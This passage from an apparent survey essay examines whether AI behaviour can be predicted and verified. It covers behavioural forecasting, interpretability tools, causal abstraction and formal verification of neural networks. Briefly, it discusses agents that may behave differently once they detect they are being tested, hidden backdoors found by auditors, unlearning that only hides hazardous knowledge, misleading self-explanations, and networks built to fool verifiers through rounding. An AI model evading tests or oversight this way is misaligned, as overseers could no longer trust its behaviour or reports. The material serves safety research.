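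The observer can still put limits on the difference between the treatments. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and both do well on treatment 1 with good blood pressure, while only type 4 does well on treatment 0. If the other 60% all did well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, treatment 1 would be 40 percentage points worse overall. In the opposite case it would be 80 points better, so the observer cannot tell which treatment is better.

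Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for ruling out an action. In this kind of example, another action has to look better even if every unobserved case favours the first. Suppose that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that patients with both good blood pressure and a good outcome made up 80% of those on treatment 1 and 30% of those on treatment 0. With the new drug, at least 80% would do well on treatment 1. At most 40% would do well on treatment 0, even if that treatment worked for all of the 10% whose blood pressure had not been good. The observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1. The more often the new conditions already occurred in the old setting, the easier it is to predict what the AI will do.

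This result limits what an observer can prove, but the observer can still form reasonable expectations. The proof treats every internal model that fits the data as possible, however strange. In practice, testers may know how developers trained the agent, and they can often try it in the new setting first. But a test always differs from real use in at least one way, and an agent that can detect this may have a reason to change its behaviour. No amount of good behaviour in tests can rule this out by itself. Bellot and colleagues conclude that researchers need to design or infer agents' internal models, which would require more than observing the agents' behaviour.

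### Predicting what training will produce

Ideally, a developer would know how a model will behave before spending money on training it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this should be easier than prediction in physics in one respect, because a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code. The equations leave out no part of the real object, but they contain millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, and the training data are too messy to satisfy the assumptions that make proofs possible.

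Researchers have instead found regularities by experiment. More computing power tends to improve performance, models retrained on new data tend to forget old material, and language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Developers use the first regularity to forecast a large model's test scores from its size, data and planned computing power. Nguyen argues that such rules usually work only in settings close to those where researchers discovered them, unlike the law of gravity, which describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. Developers can also learn little from a forecast test score about whether the model will deceive its users or seek power. The riddled basins that Ly and Gong found make forecasting harder still, because two almost identical training runs could produce networks that disagree on some inputs.

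Developers can also try to make a trained model easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes the agent until the method predicts its worst risks more accurately. Better forecasts could help a company decide how much supervision an agent needs. The fine-tuning does not necessarily make the agent safer, because an agent can fail seriously at a predictable rate.

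### The physicists' early warning

In October 2026 news outlets reported that a simple formula could predict when a chatbot would turn harmful. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* traces the claim to a study by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, published in *Patterns* on October 8. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models. Johnson and Huo's May 2026 preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, gives the same figures and explains how they arrived at them.

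The method averages the network's internal vectors for the conversation so far to get a single vector, C. It makes another vector, B, from six acceptable phrases such as "The Earth is round", and a third, D, from six unacceptable ones such as "The Earth is flat". If C · D is greater than C · B, the formula predicts unacceptable content immediately. Otherwise, it predicts acceptable content first. The model later switches if B · D is greater than B · B, because each acceptable sentence then pulls the conversation towards the unacceptable phrases. The number of acceptable sentences or phrases before the switch is approximately

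n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B))

Johnson and Huo's February preprint illustrates the idea with the two-dimensional vectors C = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). C · B (0.32) is greater than C · D (0.21), so the answer starts acceptably. But B · D (0.72) is greater than B · B (0.64), so it later becomes unacceptable. The formula gives 0.998, which rounds up to one acceptable sentence before the switch.

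In the main test, Johnson and Huo asked seven models, including GPT-2, whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. The models had between 124 million and 12 billion weights. The formula had to predict only whether unacceptable content would appear immediately or later. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases, or 18 of 19 when two cases close to the boundary are excluded.

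They compare this with a 50% success rate from guessing, but if one outcome is more common, always guessing that outcome would be right more than half the time. In the February version, which tested six of the smaller models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, and always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. A method no more accurate than that would still get 16 or more right about 9% of the time by luck. The cases also all come from the same three questions, and in the May version the program generates the first token of the answer before making its prediction.

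The evidence about modern chatbots is weaker. The researchers could not calculate the formula for ChatGPT because its internal vectors are not public. They argue that published results fit the general pattern, including a March 2026 study in which ten chatbots gave harmful answers to increasingly violent requests at rates from 31% to 100%. Many other explanations would also fit those results.

They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Undesirable replies were more likely when more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable, but the length of the conversation made no clear difference. This analysis used labels attached to the messages rather than the formula. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the first version of the theory, attributed the switch to the model's attention spreading more thinly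 as a text grows, which is somewhat at odds with the lack of a clear effect from length.

When the researchers asked the same questions about vaccines, violence and self-harm in two orders, all the answers were unacceptable in one order and acceptable in the other. This matters for any forecast based on tests, because a failure rate measured with separate questions may not apply to a conversation. The formula itself is an interesting hypothesis about small models without safety training, but it is far from a working warning system for the chatbots most people use.

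### Scoring the forecasts

Developers could settle much of this by publishing forecasts before each release and letting outsiders score them afterwards. Each forecast would have to state the behaviour, the kind of requests, the expected rate with a margin of error, and how the scorers would recognise a failure. The scorers could compare the forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Records from billions of real requests would also show whether the extrapolation from the riskiest prompts holds far beyond the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

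Forecasts for new settings need a separate test, in which outsiders choose the settings after the developer has committed to a prediction method. If the method works for familiar kinds of requests but fails in the new settings, larger tests on familiar requests will not fix it. Johnson and Huo's formula needs a similar test on current open-weight assistants, with questions they did not choose, and it would have to do better than always guessing the more common outcome.

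## Whether learned representations can be read well enough to predict and explain

Observing a model's behaviour may not reveal what it will do in a new setting. In the medical AI example, two different internal models produced the same choices until the hospital introduced a second drug. Someone with the weights can also look inside the network, but this helps only if people can turn billions of numbers into something they can reason about.

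Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that learned representations cannot be read well enough to predict and explain a network's behaviour. In Worden's view, engineers trust a device because they have a theory that predicts its output for any input, and they use tests to check the theory. Worden imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but these don't show whether the next answer will be right, since any other entry in the table could be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because a short theory explains why it works for every pair of numbers.

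Worden compares a large neural network to the table. In Worden's view, the only theory of the network would be a list of its billions of weights, and the only way to predict its output from the list would be to run the network on the exact input in question. Worden thinks no future engineer or superintelligence could do better.

The argument shows that a list of weights makes a poor theory, but it depends on the assumption that no shorter theory exists. A calculator contains an enormous number of atoms, and an engineer's theory of it leaves out almost all of them. If a network had learned an orderly method of multiplying, anyone who found the method could predict its answers without tracking every weight. Worden's own example of a steam locomotive supports the same point. The machine is complicated, but engineers can leave streets, fields and beaches out of the safety case because it runs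 on rails. Only research can show whether language models have comparable constraints.

### Running a network and explaining it

Running a copy of a network on a prompt shows what the original will do with that prompt. An explanation should cover many prompts, identify what mattered in them, and show what would have happened if that had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who can record and change anything in a living brain. Those scientists would still have to work out what the activity was for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, already have this kind of access to the networks they study and face the same problem.

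One of the simplest tools for reading representations is the probe, a small formula that extracts one piece of information from a network's internal vectors. To build a probe for refusals, researchers collect the vectors for many prompts, note which prompts the model refused, and fit a formula such as w · h + b, where h is the vector. A result above zero predicts a refusal. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but in a two-entry example with w = (2, 1), b = −1 and h = (0.8, −0.3), the result is 0.3, so the probe predicts a refusal.

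An accurate probe shows that the network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. If most of the refused prompts mentioned weapons, a probe trained to predict refusals might have learned to detect weapons, while the network refused for some other reason. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that a probe can be highly accurate even though pushing the activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change the network's behaviour.

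Researchers therefore also intervene by adding a vector to the internal state (steering), switching off part of the network (ablation), or copying a pattern from a run on another prompt (activation patching). Because a forward pass involves no random draw, they can repeat it with one pattern changed and see exactly how the probabilities of the next token change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results. If changing a layer makes a model refuse more often, the layer affects refusals on the prompts tested, but other parts may too, and the change may not work against a new trick for getting round the model's training. An intervention can also affect unrelated subjects, as Ravfogel and colleagues found when they edited facts.

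Probes find only what researchers already know to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for a list of basic patterns, called features, without being told what they mean. It approximates each internal vector as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and each a says how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many features at once, so most of the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "legal language".

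The result is one compact description of the vectors, and others may fit equally well. If every cheerful text in the data is about holidays and every gloomy one is about work, no method can determine from the data whether a feature represents mood or subject. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

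Circuit tracing combines these tools. Researchers replace parts of the network with features that approximate them, then measure how strongly each active feature influences later ones on a single prompt. They use these measurements to diagram the steps from prompt to output, then check the diagram by intervening on the real network.

### A rhyme planned before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known traced case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. This suggests that the model was considering rhymes in advance rather than looking for one only when it reached the end of the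 line.

The researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at the line break, and the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of change at other positions had no effect.

The internal state at the line break thus carries information about a token that the computer will not draw for several more steps. The features change the probabilities but do not determine which token is drawn, because two candidates were active together and the draw of any word in between could lead the line elsewhere.

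Anyone who can run the model could also measure those odds by resampling from the line break. Reading the features takes a single pass and also shows which pattern produces the odds and where to change it. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other models do not all work this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But patching the pattern there showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on it. In the others, the probe detected information at the line break that did not influence the rhyme.

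Those models may store the plan somewhere else. *What's the plan?* (2026) applies simpler steering methods to many models. Most of the open ones with up to 30 billion weights store the relevant information at the last word of the first line rather than at the line break. Steering could change the later rhyme, as well as an answer, such as "whale", to a question.

How far ahead models plan also depends on how planning is defined. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if the same internal pattern helps to cause both the later word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and switching it off changes the article. With rhyming couplets, models often settled on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom prepared for it far in advance. Someone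 who reads the coming rhyme from a model's representations may therefore still know little about the rest of the line.

### The dispute over single neurons

All these methods need a unit to read, and the obvious one is the neuron. In a language model, a neuron computes a number for each token, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the network's internal state. Researchers largely stopped using neurons as the unit because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and used sparse features instead.

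Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread that evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, when a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in a 2023 study of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

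Cammarata thinks most of the apparent muddle arises because neurons extend what they detect in small, reasonable steps during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

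Two studies in November supplied more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined a Qwen model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given this description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Random passages rarely mention Colorado, for example, so a high score for a neuron that responds to Colorado does not show that its description distinguishes Colorado from Utah.

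In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons add to the output rather than what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on these unrelated inputs, but an automatic description of when it fires does not mention "John".

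*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an independent reply, questions what follows for larger models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. Although larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, they needed more neurons per token.

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
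|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 90% estimate concerns what individual neurons do, and inneratom-ai has yet to publish a test of it. These figures do not contradict the estimate, but they show how much would remain to be explained if it were right. An engineer can know what every logic gate in a processor does and still be unable to say what a program will print. Similarly, a list of 286,000 accurate labels for one token is hardly a theory in Worden's sense.

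Explaining a particular behaviour can require far fewer components than explaining the whole network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons work as well as sparse autoencoder features for keeping this number small, and they traced circuits of neurons that affect the output when altered. If that holds widely, researchers can skip the sparse autoencoder and its approximation errors. They would still need to show that their account of how the neurons work together is correct.

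### Testing an account against the network

Causal abstraction makes that test exact by making the same change to a simple account and to the network, then checking whether the two still agree. Geiger and colleagues use a task in which a network receives two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural account has three steps: check the first pair, check the second, then compare the results.

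A hand-built network can follow these steps with neurons that are easy to read. For the first two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each replaces negative results with zero. Both neurons output zero only when the inputs are equal, so together they record whether the first pair matches. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair.

To test the account, researchers run the network on one input, then run it again with part of its internal state copied from a run on another input.

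| Run | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer according to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | yes | yes | yes |
| Other input | no | yes | no |
| Original input, with the first-pair pattern from the other | no (copied) | yes | no |

If the network also changes its answer to "no" in the last run, it has passed one test. The share of such tests that it passes is the interchange intervention accuracy. In general, the account is an exact abstraction if

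τ(network after change i) = account after change ω(i)

for every change under consideration. Here τ translates the state of the network into the terms of the account, and ω translates the changes. This is a stricter standard than matching outputs, since a network that had memorised the right answers could match every output without containing anything that records whether the first pair matches.

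Trained networks are less neatly organised than hand-built ones. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no group of neurons corresponded to the steps of the account. The steps appeared only after the researchers rotated the space of internal vectors. The method's main weakness turned out to be the question of how much freedom to allow when matching the network's vectors to the steps.

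### When many accounts fit

An explanation that passes its tests would be more convincing if no other explanation passed them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was so for a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and to give 1 if either is true.

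In one study, researchers found 85 different parts of a network that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. Each part had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in all. The researchers also chose two possible methods of computing XOR and searched the network for them. They found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly under interventions.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers.

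*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any translation between a network's internal states and an account of how it works, every account fits every network that performs the task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs leave different internal states, that any output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the account. A sufficiently complicated translation can then identify the exact input from the internal state, compute the answer the account requires, and select a state that produces it. An account can therefore fit because of what the translation computes, even if the network works differently.

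This happened in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They tested the account that the network first determines the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, the account passed 100% of the intervention tests on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

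Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title of their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics found "activity" that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. An obvious safeguard is to run every method on a random network as well, and to count only the difference in results.

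### Which accounts deserve belief

One reply is to restrict the translation. Sutter and colleagues themselves found that linear translations, such as rotations, fitted the sentences about names well only near the end of training, about when the network became able to do the task. Under further conditions, such a restriction can also reduce the number of rival accounts. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that if two accounts share the same causal structure and their internal factors depend linearly on the inputs, they can differ only in how they measure those factors, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature. But nobody has shown that language models always store information linearly, and some small networks clearly do not.

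Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept the theorem and conclude that fitting a network is only a minimal requirement, since many useless accounts will fit it too. A good account must also predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and our account is that the child checks each pair and then compares the results. If that is right, the same skill should work with arrows that point up or down. If it doesn't, the account was wrong or too broad, however well it fitted the faces.

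The experiment on names supports this reply. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible translation on names that were not in its training data, and it did badly because it had memorised particular cases. The original intervention tests had not revealed this.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that several accounts fit. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently, and this causes no practical problems because both give the same predictions. The 45,000 interpretations of the XOR network also give the same outputs in every case, since there are only four possible inputs. But accounts that have matched so far may give different predictions when someone retrains the network, edits it, or relies on it outside the tested cases. Researchers can test rival accounts by finding a case where their predictions differ and running it.

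### Whether reading predicts better than watching

The accounts that survive are worth the effort only if people can learn something from them that they can't learn from the outputs. One of the clearest positive results comes from a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues describe. The researchers located the internal variables that a model uses for a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. They then changed details that should not matter, such as giving the price in Turkish lira. They could predict whether the model would answer correctly by checking whether the new prompt put the right values into those variables. This worked even on variants that could defeat other prediction methods.

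This is the kind of simplicity that Worden says cannot exist. It covers a range of inputs and lets researchers predict which ones will fail. But it works for only one narrow task at a time, and researchers have to know roughly what the model is computing before they can find the variables.

Probes can make broader forecasts with less understanding of the mechanism. In 2025 Chan, Yong and Bach tried to predict whether reasoning models would give harmful final answers. A linear probe on the models' internal vectors did better than people and language models who read the written reasoning, which was sometimes misleading. The probe could also make its forecast before the reasoning was complete. Such a probe can warn a company in time to stop a harmful answer, but it doesn't explain why the model would produce that answer. It also learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy on familiar requests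 may not carry over to new ones.

Neurons have a more mixed record as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what they respond to and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a trained classifier. Understanding the network's parts seems to add little when someone has plenty of labelled examples and only wants to detect a known problem.

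Understanding may matter more when nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in the retrained model. Some of the models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger and that tests of the outputs can easily miss. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. These models answered as if they had forgotten, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, so someone who relied on the answers alone would have underestimated what the models might do later.

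The auditor in these experiments had an advantage, since there was a hidden behaviour to find and an original model to compare against. The search is harder when the behaviour, if it exists, emerged in the first round of training.

### Asking the model about itself

A model might also be able to report its own internal state, so that researchers would not have to read it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions from the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it had some access to facts about itself that were not in its outputs. The advantage appeared on simple questions but not on more complicated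 ones, such as those about longer answers.

Later results, including those of Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, are less encouraging. Circuit tracing shows one way self-reports go wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts people wrote, and developed its own method of adding without being taught it. Someone who relied on the explanation could predict the right sum but would be misled about where the model makes mistakes.

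### A contest between readers and watchers

These studies use different models, tasks and comparison methods, so they do not show how much reading representations adds in general. A direct contest between two teams would show this. One team would get a model's weights and every tool for reading them, while the other could only send the model prompts and see its answers. Both would have the same limited computing budget and would publish their forecasts before the organisers revealed the test. Without that limit, the first team could run a copy of the model on every test prompt, which would not test whether reading works.

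The test would have to include conditions that neither team had seen, such as a new tool, changed instructions, or further training. Organisers could hide behaviours in some models and leave others alone, to measure false alarms as well as discoveries. The readers would also have to apply their methods to a network with random weights. If they found a convincing "plan" or "motive" there, the judges could discount similar findings in the real model.

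The readers should also state which internal pattern each forecast depends on, and what the network would do if the organisers changed that pattern. A forecast could be correct only because a probe had picked up a coincidence, but that would be much less likely if changing the pattern altered the behaviour as the readers had predicted.

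## What can be formally verified

A forecast that does well in tests may still be wrong on inputs that nobody tried. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Engineers already do this for some processors, railway signals and aircraft software. In a system built on a language model, they could try to prove properties of four different things.

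| Object of the proof | Example of a statement to prove |
|---|---|
| The network's function, from an input to a set of scores | No small change to this image changes the label with the highest score |
| The sampler, from scores to a token | It never picks a token that an engineer has blocked |
| The output distribution for one prompt | Answers containing a private email address have a total probability below 1% |
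| The whole system in its surroundings | No payment leaves the account without a person's approval |

A proof about one of these may imply nothing about the others. For example, Qin and colleagues verified the software that serves a model, not what the model will write.

### Checking infinitely many inputs

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Let x* be an input and D the set of all inputs within a chosen distance of it. Let f(x) be the score of the label that the network gives x*, minus the highest score of any other label. The statement to prove is

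f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D

Suppose a tiny network reads one number from a sensor and labels the situation "safe" if f(x) is positive, where

f(x) = 1.5 − a − b, with a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

Here a and b are ReLU neurons, a common type that replaces negative values with zero. The sensor reads 0 but could be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. Testing a thousand values between −1 and 1 would leave the values in between untested. A verifier can work with ranges instead. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so f(x) is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove the statement because it is calculated as if a and b could both be 1, which is impossible.

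The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and f(x) is at least 0.5. If x is negative, a is 0 and f(x) is again at least 0.5. The label is therefore "safe" for every possible reading.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it handles. Working with ranges alone is sound but incomplete, since it failed to prove a true statement in this example. Splitting can make the method complete, but the number of cases can double with each neuron that could be either on or off. Fifty such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases, although good bounds often deal with many at once.

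In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a solver for ReLU networks and proved that checking whether such a network meets a requirement is NP-complete. One forward pass can confirm that a given input breaks the requirement, but finding such an input or ruling it out may take a very long search. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast general method for any of them, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, so it does not prevent engineers from verifying particular networks. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

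### The scale of current tools

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won the main track, proving 1,982 statements and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it computes ranges quickly on a GPU and splits the problem where the ranges are inconclusive.

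The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, but some of the statements about it allowed only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The competition's image-transformer problems used two networks, with 68,000 and 76,000 weights, that labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Qwen3-235B, the model that Thinking Machines asked about Feynman, is about three million times larger than either.

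Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. Researchers trained six image networks specifically to make their robustness provable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per statement, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 statements about these networks undecided. One of the networks labelled 83.5% of images correctly, but its labels were both correct and provably robust for only 66.0%.

The verifiers are also complicated programs with faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. In the long term, the organisers aim to require every tool to output its proofs, which a simpler program could check.

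### When the deployed network differs from the one in the proof

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can break a guarantee. They took an image that a verifier had approved and darkened it until the verifier only just approved it. They found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, then made random adjustments of less than one part in a million until rounding errors changed the label, which the verifier had reported to be impossible. Rounding errors differed between software implementations of the same network, so each implementation needed its own search.

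*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that requiring a safety margin larger than any likely rounding error, such as f(x) ≥ 0.01, is not enough if an attacker supplied the network. In a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. An attacker could build a network that gives the right labels when the sum is 1 and reversed labels when it is 0. In exact arithmetic the sum is always 1, so the network looks safe. Szász and colleagues built networks whose output depends on the order or precision of the additions, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' behaviour correctly.

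Verifying a network is much easier if engineers fix the order in which it adds numbers, because the verifier otherwise has to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues prove that working with ranges is reliable for a simple sum if the verifier uses the same number format as the network and knows which orders of addition give the lowest and highest results. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that compute with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order.

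### Ruling out a text under every seed

A proof about a model's scores does not by itself establish what the model will write, because the software uses those scores to sample the text. Unless the software removes some candidates before sampling, any text is possible in theory, so the model cannot meet a requirement that it never write a particular text. An engineer can either change the sampler or require only that the probability of that text stay below a limit.

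Constrained decoding changes the sampler by adding a small, ordinary program that tracks the text so far. Before each draw, the program sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero and rescales the rest. In the three-colour example, blocking "green" removes its section of the line from 0 to 1, so no draw can land on it. This guarantees that no blocked token is drawn, whatever the seed, prompt or weights. An engineer has to verify only the program, not the network.

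The program has to check the resulting text rather than individual tokens. For example, to keep "password" out of an answer, it must block both the token "password" and the token "word" when it immediately follows "pass". It can also require a format, such as one of five permitted commands, by blocking every token that cannot lead to any of them. If the rules leave no permitted token, the program has to stop or go back to an earlier token.

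Constrained decoding can block a string, but the model can still convey the same idea by writing "p-a-s-s-w-o-r-d" or describing the word. The method can also distort what the model writes. Suppose an answer starts with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. After "yes", 99% of continuations break the rule, and after "no", none do. About 92% of the model's original answers that obey the rule therefore start with "no". But constrained decoding still starts with "yes" 90% of the time, because that token breaks no rule, and then forces the model into continuations it would otherwise have chosen only 1% of the time.

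### Bounding the probability of a violation

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such a constraint. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) therefore verifies the unconstrained model by computing bounds on the probability that its answer to a given prompt breaks a rule.

Their program builds a tree of possible beginnings of the answer, called prefixes. At each step it takes the most probable prefix that it has not yet dealt with and uses one forward pass to extend it with every possible next token. When it reaches a complete answer, it checks the rule. If V is the total probability of the answers found to break the rule and U is the probability it has not yet resolved, then

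V ≤ probability of a violation ≤ V + U

Suppose the program has resolved 97% of the probability, and answers carrying 0.5% of the total break the rule. The other 3% could all be harmless or all be violations, so the violation rate lies between 0.5% and 3.5%. This proves that the rate is below 5% and disproves a claim that it is below 0.1%. The program would have to explore further to settle whether it is below 1%. Unlike a margin of error from test runs, these limits can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

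Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always exploring the most probable prefix resolves everything above a given probability with the least computation. Prefixes of the same length exclude one another, so fewer than 1,000 of any given length can have a probability above 0.1%. This keeps the computation manageable, but the answers have to be short. A long text is improbable as a whole even if each of its tokens is nearly certain, so a search that stopped at 0.1% would rarely reach the end of a 1,000-token text, and the limits would stay close to 0% and 100%.

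The researchers tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, and capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was more than 10%. In the toxicity test, they added system prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Of 300 such prompts, the program proved that 279 were risky for Llama 3.3 70B and that one was safe, and left 20 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

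A rival method drew random answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones, but it proved only 34 prompts risky. This comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage because it requires certainty. For models as toxic as Llama was in this test, a few ordinary samples would convince almost anyone that a prompt was risky. If a prompt's violation rate were at most 10%, the chance of seeing 15 or more violations in 20 random answers would be about one in 100 billion.

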